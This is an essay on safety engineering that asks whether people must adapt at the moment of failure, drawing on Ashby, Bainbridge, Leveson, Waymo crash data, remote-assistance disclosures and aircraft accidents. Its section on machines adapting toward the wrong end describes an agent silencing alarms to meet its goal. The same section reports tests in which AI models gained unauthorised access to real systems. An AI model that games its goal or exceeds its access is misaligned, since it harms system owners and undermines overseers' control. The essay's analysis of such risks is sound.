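The general rule follows from the fact that no letter appears twice in a column. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome against only one disturbance. A regulator with *c* responses can hold at most *c* disturbances to the same outcome, so *r* disturbances must lead to at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. If "variety" means the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

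variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

A regulator needs more varied responses to keep outcomes steady when conditions vary more. If patients differ in ways that matter to their treatment, forcing nurses to treat them all identically will make the results more varied.

That proviso, the condition about the columns, often fails. If one response works equally well against *k* different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to watch and parry every thrust, with a tortoise, which needs much less variety because its shell deals with blows and bites alike.

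Ashby's law does not support the fourth premise. Ashby points out that the law does not depend on what the regulator is made of, because it only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. It limits a nurse and a pump in the same way if each has three possible responses.

In David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, an adaptive unit is anything that adjusts to events, such as a nurse, a control room or a company. Because resources are finite and the world keeps changing, each unit can adapt only so far, and sooner or later something happens near or beyond its limit. A brittle system then collapses suddenly, while one with graceful extensibility can adapt further, often because neighbouring units help, as when a hospital moves nurses from a quiet ward to a crowded one.

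The capacity to adapt is almost certainly finite, but the rest of the theory needs testing. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) compared the theory's ten propositions with the history of the Fyra, a high-speed train that began running between Amsterdam and Brussels in December 2012, years late. The railways withdrew every train less than six weeks later, after one lost a base plate because of ice and others had repeated problems. Most of the propositions matched the record. This is a weak test, because the researchers chose a case they already knew to be a failure of adaptation, and broad propositions are easy to match to a failure afterwards.

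The case better shows the limits of human adaptation. The railways had little experience of building high-speed trains, so they signed a contract that left design and construction to the supplier. This arrangement limited their chances of noticing problems early, and drivers could not have made up for that by adjusting to conditions on the day.

### Simplifying, confining and stopping

Engineers can often reduce the difference between specified and real conditions, although in the third premise it is a given that something must absorb. Hollnagel concedes part of this in a passage from his 2014 book that Leveson quotes. He writes that separating the parts of a system sometimes solves the problem, but that this doesn't work for a growing number of systems. Without a measure of tractability, it is hard to check whether the number is growing.

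Ashby lists three ways to make regulation possible when it looks impossible. One is to enlarge the regulator, as adding people does. Another is to lower the standard for an acceptable outcome. The third is to find that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. Engineers can also reduce the disturbances.

Driverless metros use doors along the platform edge to reduce the kinds of disturbance a train's controller must handle. Suppose the controller has three responses and faces twelve kinds of disturbance, nine of which involve people or objects falling from the platform. If each disturbance needs its own response, the twelve must lead to at least four different outcomes, some of which will probably be bad. With platform doors, only three kinds remain, and three responses may be enough. The doors create a new danger, since a passenger can get trapped between them and the train, but designers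 can concentrate on that gap instead of the whole length of the track.

A train that brakes to a halt ends up in the same state whether the cause was an obstacle, a broken sensor or an unreadable signal. Like a tortoise's shell, braking protects against many disturbances, including many the designer never thought of. Ashby calls lowering the standard, here by accepting a stopped train, a "somewhat trivial" solution, but for safety it is often an excellent one, as with the railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks.

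How far this argument applies depends on the system. Bainbridge writes that when shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward answer is to automate it. But aircraft in flight and many hospital systems can't stop safely. If a pump is delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, the "anything else" rule that suits most infusions could kill the patient.

### The case for constraining variability

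Hollnagel and colleagues make the wider claim that nobody can manage safety by constraining normal work. They worry that suppressing variability would suppress good outcomes too. This worry is reasonable, but few safety engineers want to eliminate all variability. A constraint usually removes a small part of it, and is worth imposing if that part does more harm than good.

Leveson has plenty of examples. Engineers have used interlocks, like the one for the valve left open after maintenance, for at least a hundred years. Prescription software can detect that a doctor has ordered a lethal dose or used the wrong unit. Automatic train protection, which Americans call positive train control, brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast. It needs no information about whether the driver is ill, asleep or looking the other way. It is a good example of an automated safety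 system, a machine or program that detects or corrects a dangerous state without waiting for a person.

Some constraints also make it easier for operators to adjust. Leveson argues that operators who don't have to worry about causing a tragedy can usually pay more attention to efficiency. A train driver with automatic protection can try to make up lost time without risking a derailment on the next curve.

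The value of a limit depends on how well it separates mistakes from deliberate decisions. Suppose doctors at a hospital write 50 prescriptions a year that exceed the limit for the drug. If 48 are typing errors, an absolute limit prevents 48 overdoses and delays two patients who need an unusual dose. If only five are errors, the same limit obstructs 45 deliberate decisions, and doctors will soon look for ways round it. In the second case, the hospital would do better with software that asks the doctor to confirm the dose, an option Leveson also mentions.

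Leveson admits that constraints can cause harm even when they are well chosen. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft. She still thinks the lock is right, because attackers are the more likely danger. Pilots may also need to damage an aircraft to save it, and software that protects the aircraft could stop them. Engineers therefore have to decide whether people or software should have final authority, which she regards as one of the hardest questions they face.

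Hollnagel and Dekker want managers to keep the variability of work "within acceptable limits", though not through constraints and compliance. That is sensible for much of what nurses or controllers do, since nobody could write down the limits. But if everyone agrees on a limit and a machine can detect when it is exceeded, as with a train's speed on a curve, it is hard to see why the machine shouldn't enforce it.

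### When there is no time for a person to adapt

Bainbridge is a main source for the claim that operators remain crucial, but she makes an exception for failures that develop too fast for them to handle. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. With somewhat less time, operators can use responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator, while machines carry out any steps the operators don't have time for. But some failures, for example in a pressurised water reactor, develop within a few seconds and without warning. For these she calls for a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". She argues against building the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

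The four premises leave out the possibility that nobody can adapt in time. Even if conditions go beyond anything the designers specified, something has to adapt, and no machine can, it doesn't follow that a person can. Sometimes nobody can, and the right conclusion is to do without the system. Leveson similarly writes that the limits of resilience should affect decisions about whether to build and operate extremely dangerous systems.

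Even where people can't act in time, someone usually has to adapt later. A car's airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for the driver to adjust it. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars killed a number of children and small adults in low-speed crashes, under conditions that went beyond what the designers had planned for. Manufacturers made the bags inflate less forcefully, and safety agencies told parents to put children in the back seat. This adaptation took several years and happened mostly in offices and laboratories.

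Stopping postpones the need for adaptation in much the same way. When a faulty sensor halts a driverless train in a tunnel, the passengers are safe for the moment, but somebody has to find the fault, reassure the passengers, and perhaps lead them out on foot. The automatic brake gives people minutes or hours to deal with the problem instead of seconds, and they can do so from a control room.

Bainbridge begins her paper by quoting Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that even highly automated electric power networks need people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". Maintenance, expansion and improvement rarely have to happen at the moment of failure, and operators can do much of the supervision and adjustment remotely.

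The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its advocates often draw. If a system is to keep working in a changing world, somebody or something must adapt somewhere, at some point. For now people do much of this, though machines that learn may take over part of it. But it doesn't follow that an operator must adapt at the moment of failure. A railway that wants to keep drivers in the cab for safety would also have to show that the relevant dangers leave a driver enough time to act, and that neither an automatic brake nor a controller further away would handle them equally well.

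## Machines that adapt

Engineers now build machines that respond sensibly to many situations nobody described in advance, and some of these machines carry passengers on public roads. The premise that only people can adjust when real conditions differ from specified ones is therefore harder to believe than it was when engineers had to write every rule a machine followed.

People who say that machines can't adapt may mean one of three things. The first is that machines fail in every situation their designers didn't foresee, which evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows is false. The second is that machines cope with only some of these situations. That is true, but it is also true of people, so it can't show that people are necessary. The third is that machines adapt toward the wrong ends, solving a problem in a way that the people relying on them would reject. Whether machines pursue the right ends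 is a separate question from how skilled they are, because a machine that can find more ways around an obstacle also has more ways to do harm.

### From written rules to trained programs

A thermostat can correct for causes of cold that nobody listed, but only by changing the heat. A driverless car has to choose among many actions in scenes that differ in thousands of details. Engineers train much of its software on examples instead of writing a rule for each scene. The trained software can respond to scenes that resemble the examples without matching any of them.

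Hollnagel and Dekker's model of a machine as a finite automaton still formally fits such a car, at least between software updates. But the car has so many possible inputs that no designer could have considered more than a tiny share of them. A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and a car's cameras record far more detail. The car can therefore work in conditions that nobody specified individually, contrary to the first premise of the argument.

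This flexibility lets the machine handle a wider range of conditions than before, but it makes the limits of that range harder to find. Engineers can read the three rules of the simple infusion pump and see which inputs they leave out, but they can't read a trained program that way. They have to look for its weak spots by testing it, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

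The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
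|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided the crashes in police reports by the miles people drove. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent below it.

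The figures for serious crashes imply that Waymo had only about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a true average as high as nine, which would still be about 85 percent below the human figure. Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to support a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over that distance.

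A separate analysis reached a similar conclusion to the company's study of its own cars, which deserves some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report even trivial bumps, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

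The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and others might judge differently. Still, an error in those judgments would have to be very large to cancel a difference of 68 percent.

Neither comparison covers driving in general, because Waymo's record is evidence only of what one company has achieved on selected roads. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Mapping reduces the variety of disturbances the car has to handle. IIHS also notes that other companies don't publish the miles their cars drive without a person, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

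It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from adapting. A computer doesn't drink, get sleepy or look at a phone, and Waymo programs its cars to obey speed limits strictly. These gains come from removing human variability, which is the traditional Safety-I remedy. But Waymo's cars also had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. At an intersection, a car has to respond to drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose actions no designer could have listed in advance, and a car that only repeated the same actions would soon hit one of them. The record is therefore strong evidence that machines can adapt in traffic.

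### The people who help the cars

If people were solving every difficult case remotely, the crash record of driverless vehicles would be evidence of human adaptation. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff advise on situations such as an unusual road closure but cannot steer. If nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff drive a stopped car out of a bad position as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

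Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which give more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 on duty around the clock, the agents work 11,760 hours a week. Even if they were never idle, that would be less than two minutes per ride, so they can't be driving the cars in any ordinary sense.

The agents' work ranges from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and it keeps controlling the brakes and avoiding collisions while the agent considers the question. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

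However, even with an average of two minutes, most rides may need no help while a few would end in the middle of the road without it. Checking this would require knowing how often the cars depend on an agent's answer, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo says in its letter that requests per mile are falling materially, but it treats the numbers as a trade secret.

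Motional, another of the seven, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 percent after improvements to the software. These shares alone don't show how the number of sessions changed. Suppose the company had 100 sessions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them for obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, obstacle sessions fell to fewer than one over the same distance, and the total fell by almost 90 percent. If obstacle sessions stayed at 90, the total grew to 1,500. The first case is much more plausible, given the improvements Motional describes, but only the number of sessions per mile could confirm it.

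According to the same letter, Motional's staff review the paths they approve or suggest, and the company can use the results as training data to improve the software across the whole fleet. So some of what looks like a machine adapting began as an adjustment by one of Motional's remote staff in Las Vegas. Software updates spread such lessons much faster than people usually do. A nurse who finds a better way to prepare a drug may never tell the next ward, but a company can send an improvement, and any mistake in it, to every car it owns.

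### Where the cars' limits show

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script as the company expands to 15 American cities. This is to be expected of a machine that adapts within limits, because a new city brings unfamiliar road layouts and local habits, and some of them will fall outside what the company has tested. The cars' official classification also includes limits. IIHS describes them as Level 4 on the scale of SAE, an engineering society, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 vehicles, which would need no human input under any conditions, do not exist yet.

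Remote help has limits too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way. The person who adapted happened to be nearby and had a job unrelated to running taxis.

In another case, Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo's agents give advice only in response to a request, so the software had presumably detected that something was unclear, but it didn't reject the agent's wrong answer. Markey's office treats the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. It is also a reason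 to doubt that adding a person always widens the range of conditions a system can handle, since someone who sees a street through a camera for a few seconds lacks much of the advantage of being there.

### Software that repairs software

A machine that repairs other machines is a harder case for the argument, because Bainbridge expected repair to remain a human job. Online services fail in ways their engineers didn't foresee, for instance when a harmless-looking change to one program overloads another. Traditional automation can restart a crashed program. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, can read the error messages, guess the cause, run commands to test the guess, and try a repair.

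In ITBench, a test that IBM researchers and colleagues published in early 2025, agents have to find faults deliberately introduced into live software and get the service working again. Agents built on the leading models of the time resolved only a small minority of the cases. That result showed that machines could do some of this work, but it is a poor guide to current agents, because language models have improved enormously since then.

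A failure rate on a benchmark also doesn't show which cases an agent should hand to an engineer. Some are hard because the evidence is missing from the records the agent can read, as when a supplier has cut the power to a building. In others, the agent could easily make the repair, but a wrong decision would do a lot of damage. For example, restoring a database from last night's copy may bring a shop back in minutes but erase every order since midnight. Somebody who answers for the business should decide whether to accept that loss, and a company can enforce this by withholding permission for such changes until an engineer approves them.

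### Adapting toward the wrong end

Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that the outcome the regulator should aim for is already known. If a company tells a repair agent to stop the alarms on a shop's website, the agent can succeed by fixing the fault or by switching off the alarms. Both are adaptations, and a designer who measures only the number of alarms can't tell them apart.

Hollnagel's principle that successes and failures come from the same kinds of behaviour applies fairly well to machines that adapt. Engineers value an agent that keeps trying when the obvious repair fails and finds a solution nobody suggested. The same persistence can lead it to use access that somebody left open by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which testers told AI models that they were in a simulation, although a setup mistake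 had connected the models to real systems. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and gained unauthorised access to some of them.

Designers don't have to accept such harm to keep an agent flexible. As with human work, they should judge each constraint by what it would remove. An agent that repairs a shop's website has no need to reach another company's computers, so blocking that access prevents a serious harm and hardly limits its work. Forbidding the agent to run any command that its designers hadn't listed would limit it much more, because it would turn the agent back into the kind of automation that can only restart crashed programs. Many constraints fall between these two, and to judge what those would remove, designers need to know how the agent usually succeeds.

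Engineers can put a program back in the same recorded situation many times, change one detail, and count how often its decision changes. Hospitals and airlines have hardly been able to do this with nurses and pilots. The reconstruction may leave out something that mattered, and the program may behave differently in a simulation than in the real world, but engineers can often get at least a rough estimate of how much the detail affects its decisions.

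### Vanishing or moving?

These developments suggest two possible futures. In the first, each update lets the machines handle more cases, requests for help become rarer, and companies eventually stop using remote agents, leaving people with little or none of the adapting to do. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and says its staffing will change accordingly.

On the other reading, people still adapt, but no longer at the moment of action. They stop steering and instead design and train the software, monitor it, and deal with the rare cases it can't handle. Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He suggests that a Waymo might count as a Level 2 vehicle, which needs a person's constant supervision, during the few tens of seconds when it is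 waiting for help. He adds that the industry has been wrong before in expecting that it would soon stop needing remote assistants.

Whether the agents count as drivers matters for deciding who is responsible after a crash, but less for measuring how much adapting they do. As the school bus case shows, a person can decide what a car does next without touching the controls. Koopman's point about past predictions is fair, though a prediction made too early may still come true.

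The current evidence fits the second reading better. In its letter, Waymo describes the remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians, and professional drivers who check the technology. But a rapidly expanding company would need many such workers under either reading, so a single year's staffing can't show which is right.

Rates per mile can also mislead. Suppose a fleet sends half as many requests per mile each year while its mileage triples. Requests seem to be disappearing, but their total number grows by 50 percent a year. Similarly, if 1,000 engineers maintain the software while the fleet's mileage grows tenfold, their hours per mile fall by 90 percent even though they work the same total hours.

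Regulators can easily pick a measure that answers neither question, as California did. The state used to require companies to report every "disengagement", or each time a test car's automation was switched off, so a routine precautionary takeover counted the same as one prompted by a software failure. The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, dropped the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks about takeovers that follow a system failure. The new rules also require data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). They are a clear improvement, but a count of immobilised vehicles will probably miss the cases in which timely advice kept a car moving.

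Deciding between the two readings would require companies to publish, over several years, the hours people spend on each kind of work (design, testing, remote advice, recovery on the street), both in total and per million miles. They would also need to report separately on cities they have served for a long time, so that expansion didn't hide the trend. If the human share is vanishing, hours should fall in every category, in total as well as per mile. If it is moving to other kinds of work, remote advice hours should fall while the others hold steady or grow.

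Hours of human work show how much people do, but not how much the machines need their help. To measure that need, a company could delay its answers to a random sample of harmless requests from cars that have already stopped somewhere safe, and record how many start moving again by themselves. Waymo's software already resolves some requests before a human agent replies, which provides a natural version of this experiment. The important number is how many times per million miles a car would have stayed stuck or done something dangerous without a person. Software companies could do the same for repair agents by counting the faults that an agent fixes alone, those that need an engineer, and those in which an engineer has to undo the agent's repair.

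A large fleet could quickly measure how often its cars need rescuing, even if they rarely do. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that cars need rescuing less than once in 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without a rescue, which Waymo's fleet covers in under two months. The result would apply only to conditions during those two months, which might not include anything like the power cut in San Francisco that left many of its cars standing at dark traffic lights. People would still be needed even if the rate were low, because a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet a once-in-a-million-miles problem about four times a week.

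## What people need in order to adapt, and what automation takes away

When a machine meets a problem it can't solve, somebody has to step in, such as a remote agent, a pilot or an engineer on call. Hollnagel writes that people can detect when something is about to go wrong and intervene before it becomes serious. Leveson replies that this is true only if designers have given them the information to notice the trouble and the means to do something about it. Bainbridge's account of industrial plants adds three conditions that depend on the person. A rescue therefore needs:

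1. practised skill
2. a current picture of what the system is doing and where it is heading
3. attention, so that the person notices the trouble in time
4. information about what the automation is doing
5. authority to act, including controls that work

Automation tends to weaken people's skill, attention and understanding of the current situation by doing the work for them. How much information and authority they have depends more directly on designers' choices.

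### Skill fades without use

Bainbridge draws on studies of operators moving an industrial process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators make few corrections, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. An experienced operator who only monitors the process for months gradually becomes a beginner again, especially in judging how much to correct and when. When such an operator takes over, their corrections may make the output swing, and they may be unable to tell whether the swings come from those corrections or from the original fault. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but monitoring has left them with less.

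Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. In 1983 Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which later generations of operators would not have.

A study of Polish doctors suggests that performance without AI can decline within months of its introduction. Four hospital centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can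 turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the 19 doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But this was an observational study in one country, with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been falling anyway. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for all of them.

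Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, because they had got used to a program pointing things out. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Bainbridge's first remedy for fading skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that is impractical, she recommends simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies. She adds that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise controlling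 the real process.

Some operators want the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. She doesn't report how well the plant ran under manual control. If the computer controls a process better than the operators do, the process runs worse while they practice. Similarly, a hospital that switched off its AI for a day to keep its doctors in practice would have to accept any extra adenomas they missed.

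### The picture and the quiet display

Operators who run a plant by hand know more than the present readings. They also keep in mind what they have just done, what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do about it. Bainbridge notes that they may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. An operator who has only been watching and suddenly has to act must make decisions with very little of it.

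Being in control also seems to help people notice faults. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. For example, a driver turning the wheel can feel the car respond late, which a passenger may miss. But Bainbridge warns that manual operators notice odd behaviour mainly in what they are controlling, and may be just as bad as anyone else at noticing changes elsewhere.

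Bainbridge bases her claim about attention on work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They caught about 85 percent of these in the first half hour, and roughly three-quarters after that. Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

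"Cannot" is somewhat too strong, since Mackworth's subjects still caught three signals out of four. But a safeguard that misses one failure in four is poor, and his signals came every few minutes, whereas a reliable plant may go months without a serious fault. Its operators have good reason to expect the next hour to be uneventful.

For this reason, Bainbridge gives the job of detecting rare faults to audible automatic alarms. Somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working, which happens even less often. Managers have tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

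A person who does stay alert may still be unable to check the computer. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and decides faster, the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge points out that a company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions, which makes it odd to rely on human judgement to check them. Checking also takes effort. She cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

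### When the automation fails

If people lose skill and awareness as machines do more, then more automation should improve their performance at routine work but worsen it when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 when they combined 18 experiments. More automation also usually lightened people's workload, but it made them less aware of the situation. The losses in awareness and in performance after a failure were most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do.

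Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether these results apply outside the laboratory. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the expected trade-off. The operators had years of training and worked in crews, whereas laboratory experiments often use students who learned a simplified task that day. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study did not measure routine performance, may have been too small to detect the trade-off, and included operators' own ratings that partly supported it. Their reply weakens the study as a refutation, but the trade-off is still better established for simple tasks than for experienced crews.

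Nor does the pattern by itself show that a company should automate less. Suppose automation improves the average result by *g* when it works and worsens it by *l* when it fails, and that it fails in a fraction *f* of cases. The average change is

(1 − *f*)*g* − *fl*.

Automation that fails once in 1,000 cases does more harm than good only if the loss in a failed case is more than 999 times the gain in a normal one. A loss that large would be unusual in colonoscopies, where one examination matters about as much as another, but it is quite possible in an aircraft, where the usual gain is a little fuel saved or a smoother ride and a badly handled failure can kill everyone on board.

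### Information: the Boeing 737 MAX

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Leveson describes flights on which the autopilot corrected for the lost thrust of a failing engine. The pilots found out only when the autopilot could no longer compensate, which left them too little time to work out what was wrong. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor for unusual changes in whatever they control.

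Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had even less information, because they didn't know about software called MCAS. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes a second crash less than five months later, which killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

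The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes what the Lion Air pilots could and couldn't know. MCAS relied on a single sensor that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated. The sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side. Boeing had intended the cockpit display to show a message when the two sensors disagreed, but the message did not work on aircraft without an optional indicator. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the wings were about to lose lift, although the instruments showed that the aircraft was fairly level and moving relatively fast.

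The captain nevertheless controlled the aircraft's height for a while. Each time MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down, he used a switch to adjust it back. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining the need to keep doing this. MCAS soon moved the tail setting from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. MCAS then activated again repeatedly. Eventually the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft was still descending.

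More information would not have solved every problem. The first officer's difficulty in handling the aircraft was already in the training records. After the crew reported a problem with the controls, an air traffic controller gave them eight changes of heading, partly because they never declared an emergency. KNKT's unranked list of nine contributing factors includes the crew's performance and the airline's maintenance records.

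Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they used a general checklist for a tail surface that moves when it shouldn't. An engineer had told them about earlier problems and the new sensor, and KNKT thinks this may have helped them. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. Hollnagel and Dekker's view that the pilots in the two crashes had little chance is a little too bleak. But a faulty sensor set off MCAS on three flights and only one landed safely, so the design relied far too heavily on the crew to rescue the aircraft.

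That landing could have prevented the crash, but the crew's entry in the aircraft's log left out the continuous stall warning and the checklist they had used, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned about them. A Safety-II advocate could fairly call the landing a success that somebody should have studied, but ordinary incident reporting would have been enough, since KNKT says the flight met the official definition of a serious incident and required an investigation.

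Boeing responded by giving pilots more information and reducing the need for them to rescue the aircraft. KNKT reports that the redesigned system compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The sensors differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight, so the redesigned system would have kept MCAS off.

### Authority: the landing at Warsaw

The pilots of the A320 at Warsaw in September 1993 lacked authority over reverse thrust, which the software blocked until the aircraft's weight compressed the landing gear on both sides. The spoilers, panels on the wings that help press the aircraft onto its wheels, would deploy only with the gear compressed or the wheels turning fast on both sides.

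To counter a crosswind, the pilot landed with the aircraft tilted to the right. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilot had selected full reverse thrust in between, but the system did not unlock until about five seconds after that. The crew had no way to override it. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

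A rough calculation suggests that even if an override had let braking of the same average strength begin when the pilot selected reverse thrust, the aircraft would still have left the runway at about 50 knots. A slower crash might have done less harm. The investigators put most of the blame on crew decisions that an override would not have corrected. The crew had landed with too strong a tailwind, too fast and too far along the runway, when they could still have climbed away and tried again.

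For Leveson, the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents both raise the question of whether pilots or software should have the final say. In both, the software was wrong about the aircraft's state, but always letting pilots override it would not be safe either. Designers have to estimate how often pilots and software will each be wrong and how much damage each mistake would do.

Formal authority to act is also useless if the equipment doesn't respond. Leveson's example is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where the tsunami flooded the electrical supply in the basement and operators couldn't take the action they needed to. She asks designers to ensure that people can see a hazard in time, have accurate information about the system, and can reverse a mistake or move to a safe state. A word processor's "undo" button can restore a deleted paragraph, but a payment or an email is much harder to reverse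 once sent. This matters now that people supervise AI agents that can send both.

### Supervising AI agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They find the Act's approach ill-suited to agents that companies design to run largely without people, and note that not every agent counts as high-risk.

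There is still little direct evidence on how people supervise agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents, most of them daily. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

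The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. They put more effort into preparing the work and reviewing the code afterwards. To prepare, they listed actions the agent must not take, agreed a plan with it, and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. This is a sensible way to avoid watching a display on which little happens. It is also a good example of the adjustments Hollnagel describes, since nobody had told the developers to work like this.

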